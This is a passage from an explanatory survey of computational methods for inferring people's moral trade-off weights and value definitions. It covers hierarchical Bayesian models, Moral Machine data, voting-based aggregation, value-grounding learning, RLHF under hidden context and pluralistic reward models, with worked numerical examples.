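P(all wᵢ, m, s | answers) ∝ P(m) × P(s) × Πᵢ [P(wᵢ | m, s) × P(answersᵢ | wᵢ)]

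This is partial pooling. Complete pooling would fit one set of weights to everyone, and no pooling would fit each person separately.

### Whose welfare counts

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses a hierarchical model to explain how children learn to trade off different people's interests. Children see only a few decisions, mostly by people close to them, yet they learn to judge cases involving strangers. In their paper, a "moral theory" is a weighted set of principles for valuing others, so its weights are trade-off weights in the sense used here.

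The model starts from a selfish agent, whose utility is its own welfare R. A moral agent adds other people's utilities to its own:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) × Rᵢ + γᵢ × Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

Here γᵢ measures how much person i cares about others in general, and αᵢⱼ measures how much she values person j. The utility is recursive because this step can be repeated. At the next level, she values other people's moral utilities, which already include their concern for others.

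A separate α for every pair of people would be impossible to learn, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive it from principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢᵖ × fᵖ(i, j)

Each fᵖ is 1 if a certain relationship holds between i and j and 0 otherwise, and wᵢᵖ is the weight i gives that relationship. The six principles cover the self, kin, the in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (a cooperative relationship between two particular people) and indirect reciprocity (shared membership of a wider cooperative group). The parameter γᵢ is 1 minus the weight i puts on the self. The first term, φᵢⱼ, is any attachment i has to j that the principles do not explain.

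Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on her kin and 0.2 on all people. She can give up 10 units of welfare to give someone else 30. Her brother belongs to both kin and all people, so his α is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and helping him scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.5. A stranger belongs only to all people, so α is 0.2 and helping scores −2. She therefore helps her brother but not the stranger. An observer who infers her weight on kin can predict how she will treat a cousin she has not yet met.

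To infer such weights, the learner assumes that people choose by the logit rule and that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the average of her group. The learner infers the group averages along with the individual weights and the hidden reciprocity relationships.

The simulations used a society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own kin and in-group. In some decisions, an agent gave something up to benefit another; in others, it chose which of two agents would receive a benefit. No two decisions were exactly alike. The learner quickly inferred the weights of its kin and in-group, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. It also identified the wider cooperative group faster than the few reciprocal relationships between pairs.

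Real people's values would be harder to infer than these agents' values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the choice consistency parameter at 5, so an agent picked an option that was better by one unit of welfare 99.3% of the time, and the stakes averaged about 10 units. They also fixed the spread within each group instead of learning it, so the learner could not discover that one group was more divided than another.

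### Two meta-values

Inferring what other people value does not determine what the learner will value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore add two meta-values, which are preferences about which weights to hold. Whether following these meta-values counts as moral revision is a separate question.

The first, external alignment, draws the learner towards the weights of the people it values. The learner maximises

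− Σᵢ αᵢ × Σₚ (wᵖ − wᵢᵖ)²

where αᵢ is how much it currently values person i, wᵖ is its own weight on principle p, and wᵢᵖ is the weight it has inferred for that person. For given values of αᵢ, the solution is an average of other people's weights in which those it values more count for more. But changing its weights changes whom it values, so the calculation has to be repeated.

In a simple example, a child's caregiver puts a weight of 0.6 on the in-group and 0.4 on self, while the only other member of the in-group puts 0.2 on the group and 0.8 on self. The child begins with an attachment of strength 1 to the caregiver and values nobody else, so it first adopts the caregiver's weight of 0.6 on the in-group. This makes it value the other member too, and it moves part of the way towards that person's weight, settling at 0.5. With an attachment of 10 it would settle at 0.58, and with an attachment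 of 0.1 at 0.42. In the simulations, strongly attached learners also copied their caregivers, while weakly attached ones ended up near the average of their group.

External alignment only mixes values that somebody in the society already holds. New combinations come from internal alignment, the second meta-value, which reduces conflict between the learner's principles and its feelings about particular people. The learner maximises

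− Σᵢ [αᵢ − Σₚ wᵖ × fᵖ(i)]²

where αᵢ includes any special attachment to person i and the inner sum is the value that its principles alone would assign. If there are no special attachments, the two already agree and nothing changes.

Suppose a learner in one of two groups of ten puts a weight of 0.5 on its in-group and none on all people, then forms an attachment of strength 1 to one outsider. No available principle singles out that person, so the best fit moves 0.1 of weight from the in-group to all people. The learner now places some value on all ten outsiders because it is attached to one. The attachment is still added to the new weights, so the mismatch reappears, and a second round would move another 0.1.

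Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare loving a saint with loving a sinner. A learner who loves a saint can copy the saint's impartial values through external alignment. A sinner has no values worth copying, but a learner who loves one can make sense of the attachment by giving more weight to all people. Hatred has the opposite effect. In one simulation, a learner with impartial values came to hate a member of its own group and narrowed its concern to kin and direct reciprocity.

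### Simulated moral change

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied change over generations by having each generation of learners observe the previous one, infer its weights and apply both meta-values. The society started with most of its weight on kin and the in-group. In each generation, a fixed share of agents formed a new attachment to someone other than their caregiver.

When agents chose at random whom to become attached to, a share of 5% led to very little cumulative change. At 15%, the society shifted completely to impartial values, but only after many generations, and at 25%, impartial values dominated after three generations. When agents instead formed attachments in proportion to how often they met, which was mostly within their own group, a share of 5% changed almost nothing, and at 25%, impartial values took around ten generations to overtake parochial ones. With internal alignment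 switched off, the average weights hardly changed at any share.

Moral exemplars changed values faster. When an impartial exemplar influenced 75% of agents in one generation, values shifted immediately, and more than when the exemplar influenced only 25%. The shift stopped growing after that generation unless the exemplar's influence continued, as it might through retold stories.

Another simulation started with impartial values and added attachments within the in-group. The society did not become more parochial, because its principles already valued those people. The authors call this a "moral ratchet effect". It depends on the attachments being positive, though: when they simulated hatred, an impartial learner's values narrowed.

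All these results follow from the assumed mechanism, and no human data were used to test it. They give conditions, such as attachments across group boundaries, under which contact between groups could change a society's values quickly, but the number of generations doesn't correspond directly to historical time.

### Fitting the Moral Machine answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the hierarchical part of the theory to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. In a typical session, a visitor considers 13 scenarios and decides in each whether the car should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. The twenty types of character include a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a doctor and a dog. Characters can be passengers or pedestrians, and pedestrians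 may be crossing legally or illegally. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people. The eventual total was 40 million decisions, according to *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025).

Kim and colleagues translate each outcome into 18 abstract features, such as how many of the people saved are female or old. A female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor", so an answer about one also provides evidence about other women and other doctors. A respondent's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features, and she chooses by the logit rule. Her 18 weights come from a normal distribution with a mean for each feature and a covariance for each pair. The covariances let the model use what it learns about one weight to estimate another. If people who give more weight to infants also tend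 to give more weight to pregnant women, a respondent's answers about infants shift the estimate of the weight she gives to pregnant women.

The main test used the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents, 130,000 decisions in all. The researchers fitted the model to samples of 4 to 128 people, using eight answers from each, and predicted the other five. They compared it with three baselines, each of which lacks some part of the model.

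| Model | Weights on | Individual weights | Learns from other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | Characters | No | Yes |
| Baseline 2 | Abstract features | No | Yes |
| Baseline 3 | Abstract features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

The second baseline is complete pooling and the third is no pooling. As the sample grew, the hierarchical model and the first two baselines predicted better, but the third did not, because other people's answers don't affect its estimates. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's margin over the second baseline to individual weights and its margin over the third to the group distribution. They show these margins in a chart but don't give percentages.

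Separate models did worse because eight yes-or-no answers cannot determine 18 weights. The "group" in this test was a sample of respondents from the whole website, so the gain came from what the site's visitors have in common and did not require a shared culture. The test did not compare the model with one that has a small number of latent classes, which would also let one respondent's answers inform the estimates for others.

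Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. Among 1,727 respondents in the United States, people answered faster when the predicted probability of swerving was further from 50%. This is some evidence that near-even predictions mark dilemmas that people find hard. The researchers suggest adding response times to the inference, since a quick answer may indicate a large difference in value.

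### One model per voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the same website's data to build a system that chooses between outcomes on society's behalf. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people and fitted a separate model to each person, without pooling. Each model has 23 weights, bᵢ, and predicts that voter i prefers outcome x to outcome z with probability

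P(x ≻ z) = Φ(bᵢ · (x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives an S-shaped curve much like the logit rule's. A car cannot consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the system averages all the voters' weights in advance and chooses the outcome that scores highest under the average.

Noothigattu and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about voting. The average weights define a summary model, which gives a probability for every possible ranking of the outcomes. One can treat each probability as the share of an imaginary electorate that votes for that ranking. The theorem covers every voting rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never makes an outcome do worse because a voter ranks it higher. Under all such rules, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place, so the designer does not have to choose a particular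 rule.

The summary's imaginary electorate can differ from the real one. Suppose two voters favour A over B by 1, and a third favours B by 3. Their average favours B by a third, so B wins every vote among the imaginary electorate. But the individual models predict that A would get 56% of the real voters' support on average. The same problem arose with the commuters, where a class with extreme utilities could outweigh a majority.

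Such conflicts were rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the summary gave the same winner as a vote based on the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how often averaging the individual models preserves the winner, not how well those models predict people's answers.

With about 14 answers per person, those models are probably weak. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters with ten features and compared the winners under the learned and true weights. The winners matched in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% after 100. The real voters gave fewer answers, and their models used more features. A model with 23 weights can usually fit 14 answers perfectly. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, as it did for the respondent who kept two promises.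 How much such a voter contributes to the average therefore depends partly on where the fitting procedure stops.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of answers and point to the shared distribution in Kim and colleagues as a remedy. Another remedy is to ask more questions. In a related project on distributing donated food, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and their individual models predicted answers with roughly 90% accuracy.

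Kim and colleagues do not settle how to combine individual values into a decision, and they regard the voting system as a natural complement to their work. The two projects use the data for different purposes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that one of the website's creators described the experiment as purely descriptive, although he and two colleagues also proposed using its results to automate decisions.

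### Work from 2025 and 2026

People may use something like a hierarchical model when they judge one another. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants repeatedly predicted how a partner would divide small payoffs, then saw the partner's choice. In the paper's model, the predictor starts with a normal distribution over the weights people place on their own payoff, on the other person's and on inequality, and updates it after every choice. This model explained participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives and more than 15,000 models that sort people into discrete types. The result gives some support to using continuous weights rather than discrete classes, at least to describe how people think about others' motives.

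The participants' starting beliefs were partly wrong. They expected others to dislike being behind more than being ahead, but the people making the choices showed the reverse. A mistaken group mean like this biases the early estimates for everyone, including typical members of the group. Fitting the mean to data reduces that risk only if the respondents resemble the people whose values the system will later estimate.

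Engineers use similar ideas to adapt AI systems to individual users. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes Variational Preference Learning as compressing a user's past preferences into a probability distribution over a hidden profile. Another method, PAL, places users in a shared space of preferences and gives each person or subgroup a reward function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that PAL can adapt to new users from a few examples.

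Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) present a method that doesn't need records of who gave which answer in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. They use principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to extract a small set of preference directions from a crowd's comparisons. The method then needs a new user's answers only to locate her along these directions. It isn't Bayesian, but it also uses the crowd's answers to interpret one person's. The experiments involved physical control tasks, with no moral questions.

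### People with rare values

Partial pooling improves estimates on average by making them worse for some people. The arithmetic is simplest if respondents give numerical ratings. Let s² be the variance of true values in the group, and v the variance of the random error in one person's average rating. The pooled estimate is

(s² × her own average + v × the group mean) / (s² + v)

Suppose the error variance of each person's ratings, v, equals the variance of true values across the group, s². The pooled estimate is then halfway between the group mean and the estimate from a person's own ratings, and pooling halves the average squared error across the group compared with using each person's ratings alone. For an individual, however, pooling reduces the expected squared error only if her true value lies within √(2s² + v) of the group mean. In this case that is 1.73 standard deviations, and about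 8% of a normally distributed group lie further out. For someone three standard deviations from the mean, the expected squared error is two and a half times what it would be using her ratings alone.

In the promise dilemma, a person is indifferent when her weight on U is one third. Someone in the most uniform of the three groups would have to keep the promise eight times in a row before her estimated weight fell that far, while someone in the middle group would have to keep it only twice. If two people with identical views give the same few answers, an assistant can therefore treat one as undecided and the other as someone who would normally break the promise.

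Learned covariances can also misrepresent unusual combinations of values. If most people who favour infants also favour pregnant women, a respondent who cares especially about infants but not about pregnancy will look typical until she answers a question that separates the two. Methods based on a few shared directions have a similar weakness, because a value that hardly anyone in the crowd holds may affect the answers too little to get its own direction. However, Kalra and colleagues report that their method generalises to new users unlike those in the original data.

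Collecting more answers from a person reduces the problem, because her answers gradually outweigh the group's, but it takes time and money. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) addresses how to divide a limited budget for human feedback among different kinds of user, given explicit priorities about whose preferences the data should represent well. A designer who spreads questions evenly will learn least about the people whose values differ most from the group mean.

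External alignment raises a related problem for rare values. Shrinkage changes only an estimate of people's values, but the averaging in external alignment changes the values that the next generation holds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ask when a minority's values would survive and when the majority would absorb them. Their simulations could not answer this because the two groups were the same size and had similar values.

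## Learning what the values mean as well as how they are weighed

Most methods for estimating how much a person cares about welfare require someone to decide first what counts as welfare. In the promise dilemma, breaking the promise scores 2 under theory U because it helps two strangers. Another person might also count the welfare lost by whoever received the promise, and score breaking it at only 1. If she gives welfare and promises equal weight, the two actions score equally and she breaks the promise half the time. An analyst who assumes the score of 2 can explain this behaviour only with a weight of one third on U, and would wrongly conclude that she cares less about welfare than about promises, when she actually has a wider idea of what welfare includes.

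Values such as safety raise the same problem. One driver thinks driving safely means keeping to the speed limit, and another thinks it means keeping pace with the traffic. If an engineer defines safety as keeping to the speed limit, the second driver will seem not to care about safety even if he does.

Since 2025, a research group in Madrid has worked on learning the definitions as well as the weights. The learned definition is a value grounding, a function that says how far a behaviour accords with a named value, before anyone weighs the values against each other. For an option e and m values, the grounding is a list of scores, G(e) = (A₁(e), …, Aₘ(e)), and person j's overall score for the option is

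Wⱼ · G(e) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ × Aᵢ(e)

The w's are trade-off weights that sum to 1. MORAL also learns its reward functions, but it fits each one to a demonstrator's behavior as a whole, so each function mixes what a value means to that person with how much they care about it.

### Grounding first, weights second

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn what each value means (its grounding) from comparisons, and then learn the weights from behaviour. Their running example shows why the comparisons need to include how much better one option is than another. A route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency scores the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, so she takes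 the motorway. A learner trained only on which route was more efficient might estimate the efficiency gap as 0.5 instead of 0.3, and would then predict the city route.

For each value and each pair of trajectories, the learner therefore receives a number:

y = exp A(τ) / [exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)]

This has the form of a Bradley-Terry probability, but here it measures how much better trajectory τ is than τ′ on that value. Compared with the motorway, the city route gets 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network learns a reward for each state and action so that the total rewards of the trajectories reproduce these numbers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories and the network fits the comparisons perfectly, the learned totals differ from the true ones only by a constant, which cancels out of every comparison.

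Few people could supply such numbers directly, so the paper suggests asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula. The formula then converts a one-point difference in ratings to 0.73 for every value. As in MORAL, the learned weights will therefore depend partly on the scales, here on how people use them.

The learner finds the weights using a form of IRL. It picks some weights, computes how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the differences.

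Both test environments were simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned groundings ranked about 99% of random pairs of trajectories correctly in Firefighters, after training on 10,000 comparisons per value, and all of them in Roadworld, after training on 7,000 per value. In Firefighters, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones.

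In Roadworld, the learned weights reproduced every driver's routes but were sometimes wrong. One driver had weights of 0.33 on comfort, 0.67 on efficiency and 0 on sustainability, but the learner estimated 0.405 for comfort, 0.447 for efficiency and 0.148 for sustainability. Faster roads in this network also save fuel, so either efficiency or sustainability can explain a preference for them. These results are close to a best case, because the learner had each simulated agent's exact policy instead of a limited sample of its behaviour.

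### When people only rank the options

People find it easier to say which option is better on a value than by how much. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses only such rankings, and a small example in the paper shows why the grounding and the weights have to be learned together when only rankings are available.

| Option | Value 1 | Value 2 (first grounding) | Value 2 (second grounding) |
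|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| e₃ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both groundings rank the options identically on each value. Suppose a person prefers e₁ to e₂ and e₂ to e₃. Under the first grounding, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the options scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which matches her preferences. Under the second, no weights can match them, because preferring e₁ to e₂ requires more weight on value 1 and preferring e₂ to e₃ requires more weight on value 2. A learner that settled on the second grounding too early would never find her weights.

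The method therefore searches for groundings that best reproduce people's judgements about each value, and among these it favours one that also lets weighted sums explain their overall choices. As a result, people's overall choices partly determine what each value means.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The choices came from the travellers, but the researchers generated the judgements about values by rule, assuming that travellers cared about time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. For example, a route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one of these features, the model could rank either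 route as more comfortable. The study can therefore show that the method recovers definitions written by researchers, but not that travellers agree on what comfort is.

With a single set of weights for everyone, the method gave comfort a weight of 0.99, although Swiss travellers probably care about time and money too. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this high weight arose from the 28% of cases where the model could define comfort freely. "Comfort" could then include any other factors that helped to explain the choices.

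They also compared several ways of fitting one set of preferences to all the travellers:

| Method | Overall choices reproduced | Value judgements reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function with no named values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |
| Grounding and weights together, without priority for the grounding | 89.5% | 64% for time, 90% for cost, 95% for comfort |
| Grounding and weights together, with priority for the grounding | 80.7% | 100% |
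| Grounding first, then weights | 75.0% | 100% |

Requiring the values to keep their intended meanings made the model considerably worse at reproducing choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer that the travellers' preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of a few simple values. Some of the difference may also arise because the first model was freer to fit noise.

The full method sorts the travellers into clusters, each with its own weights, and gives each solution a score:

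conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

Representativeness is the share of a traveller's choices that her cluster's weights reproduce, averaged over all travellers. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so adding a cluster that is nearly the same as another lowers it. Using two clusters gave the best score but reproduced only 81.5% of choices, so the researchers preferred three, which reproduced 84.5%. On average, about 262 travellers were in a cluster with a weight of 0.92 on comfort, 88 in one with 0.70 on time and 0.26 on comfort, and 38 in one with 0.89 on cost.

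Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but only 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost cluster but 8% of the sample. The method formed the clusters without information about trip purpose, so this is some evidence that they reflect real differences. The pattern also suggests that the clusters are not moral outlooks, since the same person could belong to the time cluster on a business trip and the cost cluster on a shopping trip.

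### A society's values in sequential tasks

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of actions. For each pair of trajectories, an agent says which is better on each value and which it prefers overall, and it can also call them equal. An agent comparing two car journeys might say that the first was safer and the second more comfortable, and that it prefers the first.

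A neural network learns a reward vector from these answers, R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, Rₘ(s, a)), with one entry for each value. Adding up an entry along a trajectory gives the trajectory's score on that value, from which the Bradley-Terry model predicts the answers. All the agents share this vector, but each cluster l has its own weights and therefore its own reward:

Rₗ(s, a) = Wₗ · R(s, a)

The learner alternates between two steps. It first assigns each agent to the cluster whose weights best reproduce that agent's overall preferences, then adjusts the reward vector and the weights to fit the answers better, giving priority to answers about individual values. Suppose two clusters currently have weights of 0.5 and 0.7 on U. An agent with either weight would break the original promise, but only an agent with the second would break the graver one, because breaking it requires a weight above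 0.6. Someone who breaks the original promise and keeps the graver one therefore joins the first cluster. Unlike a latent class model, this method puts each agent in only one cluster. It also merges clusters whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

Meanwhile, the learner trains a policy that can follow any set of weights, so the policy can act differently for each cluster. Like LEMUR, the learner keeps collecting answers during training, here about its own recent trajectories, so that the rewards stay reliable as the policy changes.

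All the test data were synthetic. A smaller version of Firefighters had 15 agents with five different sets of weights. In the other environment, Multivalued Car, 28 agents with 14 sets of weights balanced reaching a destination (achievement), respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). Within each environment, every agent had the same true reward vector, so the agents agreed by design about what the values mean.

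The table shows how well the new method and two others reproduced comparisons not used in training. One is the 2025 method, which asks no further questions during training. The other is PbMORL, Mu, Luan and Jia's method for preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning, which does not look for clusters.

| | 2025 method | PbMORL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preferences | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
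| Firefighters: professionalism | 86.0% | 86.3% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters: proximity | 85.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Car: overall preferences | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: achievement | 77.5% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Car: safety | 68.2% | 75.0% | 88.3% |
| Car: comfort | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |

In the car environment, PbMORL predicted overall preferences almost as well as the new method, but it was 13 percentage points worse at identifying which trajectory was safer. A model can therefore predict people's choices fairly well while representing one of the values behind them inaccurately. Someone who used such a model to find the safest route could get a bad answer.

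The new method also produced better policies. In Firefighters, the maximum loss of its cluster policies across sets of weights, relative to the best available policies, averaged 0.17, compared with 1.24 for PbMORL and 46.7 for the 2025 method. It usually found four or five clusters there, close to the true five. In the car environment, it usually found only four to six, although the agents had 14 sets of weights. Some pairs of clusters had different preferences but led to the same policy.

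The method needs far more answers than people could give. Its published settings imply that one run of Firefighters asked the 15 simulated agents for about 1.3 million pairwise judgements, each covering both values and the overall preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will require fewer questions.

All three papers assume that people largely agree on what the values mean. The researchers think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine but may be false in multicultural societies. Asking about each value separately at least lets them detect disagreement. If 60% of people think one journey is safer and 40% think the other is, no shared grounding can match more than 60% of their answers about that pair. A method that asked only for overall preferences would have to treat this disagreement as a difference in weights, or as noise.

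Like the classes of commuters, the clusters all add up the same goods with different weights, so they are not rival moral theories. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accordingly describe their framework as welfarist utilitarian.

### One reward for a divided population

Developers often train language models without using named values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that get high rewards.

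Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when annotators' answers depend on hidden context, meaning anything that influences the annotators but is missing from the reward model's input. This can include the annotator's identity or the question she is answering. For example, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines comparisons of how helpful responses are with comparisons of how harmless they are. The input to a single reward model trained on all of them doesn't include which value each annotator was judging, whereas the Madrid group's method keeps that information.

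Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a single reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option. The result assumes unlimited data and that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to break a promise in order to help two strangers. The chatbot can advise breaking it, advise keeping it or avoid the question. Sixty percent of the annotators follow U and prefer the responses in that order. The other 40% follow D and rank advising the user to keep the promise first, avoiding the question second and advising the user to break it last. All annotators answer according to their own ranking, without mistakes.

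| Response | Preferred to the first alternative | Preferred to the second alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the promise | 60% (over keep) | 60% (over avoid) | 0.6 |
| Keep the promise | 40% (over break) | 100% (over avoid) | 0.7 |
| Avoid the question | 40% (over break) | 0% (over keep) | 0.2 |

The paper's formula also compares each option with itself, which does not change the order. The reward model gives the highest reward to advising the user to keep the promise, although 60% of annotators prefer the advice to break it. If avoiding the question has a reward of 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for advising the user to break the promise and 1.55 for advising the user to keep it. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators prefer the advice to keep the promise, but only 40% do.

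Without the evasive response, breaking the promise would beat keeping it by 60% to 40%. Adding the evasive response changes the outcome, even though nobody likes it best, because keeping the promise then gains from being everyone's first or second choice.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Suppose the followers of U score breaking the promise at 2, keeping it at 0.5 and avoiding the question at 0, while the followers of D score them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Weighting these scores by group size gives totals of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2. An agent using expected choiceworthiness with population shares as credences would therefore advise breaking the promise. The reward model would rank keeping it highest, although both learned from the same annotators.

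Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the stakes harms a minority. Most users of a college admissions chatbot come from wealthy families and slightly prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. RLHF would train the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which would benefit most users slightly but seriously harm the students who need the money.

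Annotators can also gain by lying. If the followers of U in the promise example claimed to prefer the evasive response to the advice to keep the promise, their favourite response, the advice to break it, would win with a Borda count of 0.6, against 0.5 for the evasive response and 0.4 for the advice to keep the promise.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution can indicate that people disagree, or that they were judging the response by different values. In their experiments with Anthropic's data, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without being given information about it. Penalising responses with wide distributions also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to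 get around a chatbot's safety training.

### Mixtures and personal reward models

Another approach is to learn several reward functions. MaxMin-RLHF (2024), from which the train study took its clustering procedure, learns a mixture of reward models. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), it then optimises an egalitarian objective to avoid favouring the majority too much. In the promise example, a mixture of two reward functions could represent both groups' rankings, but the chatbot would still need a rule for combining their scores. Weighting the scores by group size favours breaking the promise. Maximising the score of the worse-off group favours keeping it, because keeping it gives each group at least 0.5.

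*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) criticises methods that sort people into groups, because people's preferences may be too fluid for stable groups to exist. It proposes a small set of reward functions, each representing a consistent viewpoint, which together match how annotators divide on each pair of responses. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, reward functions with about 60% of the total weight should score it higher. This reproduces the amount of disagreement without assigning anyone to a group, but the weights are still population shares.

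PAL gives each user a personal reward by learning a set of typical preference profiles and representing the user as a mixture of them. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), this mixture gives the user an ideal point, and responses closer to it get higher rewards. SynthesizeMe takes a more readable approach, described in *P-GenRM* (2026). A language model suggests explanations for a user's past choices, writes a persona that captures her preferences, and picks out her most informative choices. These become part of a prompt for the model that judges new responses.

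This work aims to predict what each user will prefer. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when differences between users help a learner find the best recommendation for each one, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models using people's histories and personal preferences. A model can do well by these standards without separating moral views from other preferences.

The groups and profiles in these models are therefore patterns of preference, and nothing in the training makes them correspond to moral theories. One profile might combine a liking for short answers with a disapproval of white lies because the same users tend to have both. Two users might share a profile for different reasons. One might prefer blunt answers because she values honesty, and the other because he is in a hurry. Asking annotators separately which response is more honest and which is better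 written would help distinguish moral views from taste, but each comparison would require several answers instead of one.

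## What choice data leave undetermined

More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish a user who wants blunt answers because she values honesty from one who is in a hurry. Similarly, several moral theories can fit a person's choices equally well if the analyst rescales the theories' scores or changes the assumptions about what mistakes the person makes. The theory the person follows may also be missing from the list of candidates, or have a form that the model cannot express.

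### Scale and consistency

Multiplying D's scores by 3 leaves D's ranking of the two actions in the promise dilemma unchanged, but a follower of D then breaks the promise with probability 0.047 instead of 0.269. One observed choice of A, which raised the credence in U from 0.5 to 0.766 with the original scores, now raises it to

0.881 / (0.881 + 0.047) = 0.949

Before any observation, the change raises the expected choiceworthiness of keeping the promise from 0.5 to 1.5, above the 1.0 for breaking it. After one A, it lowers the figure from 0.234 to 0.153, because it reduces D's credence by a larger factor than it raises D's score. An engineer who inflated D's scores to give duties more influence would therefore reduce that influence as soon as the agent saw someone break a promise.

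An observer cannot tell tripled scores from a tripled β, however often the question is repeated, because the logit rule depends only on their product. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with logit errors of a known β determine the scale of the rewards, because people err more often when two options are close. Without errors, even unlimited comparisons leave the scale open. Since the information about scale comes entirely from the errors, it is only as reliable as the assumed pattern of error.

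This affects the choice between policies 3 and 10 in the Dutch transport study, where share-weighted utility favoured policy 3, which had the lower tax, over policy 10, which had fewer deaths. Multiplying the Financially-driven class's utilities by 0.4 gives 0.36 for policy 3 and 0.43 for policy 10, which reverses the order, as does any factor below about 0.52. Policy 10 would therefore rank higher if greater consistency had roughly doubled this class's coefficients. That is possible, since looking only at the tax is easier than balancing four consequences and may lead to fewer mistakes.

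This problem does not affect all the estimates. The amount of tax a class would accept to prevent a death is a ratio of two of that class's coefficients, so the class's consistency cancels out. For comparisons between theories, the observer can at least treat the scale as uncertain. If followers of D are equally likely to behave as the original scores predict or as the tripled scores predict, they choose A with an average probability of 0.158, and observing one choice of A raises the credence in U to 0.848. More choices would show which set of scores predicts better. But this would still measure consistency, and an agent needs a separate scale to decide how much D's concerns should count when it acts.

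### Normalising theories before comparing them

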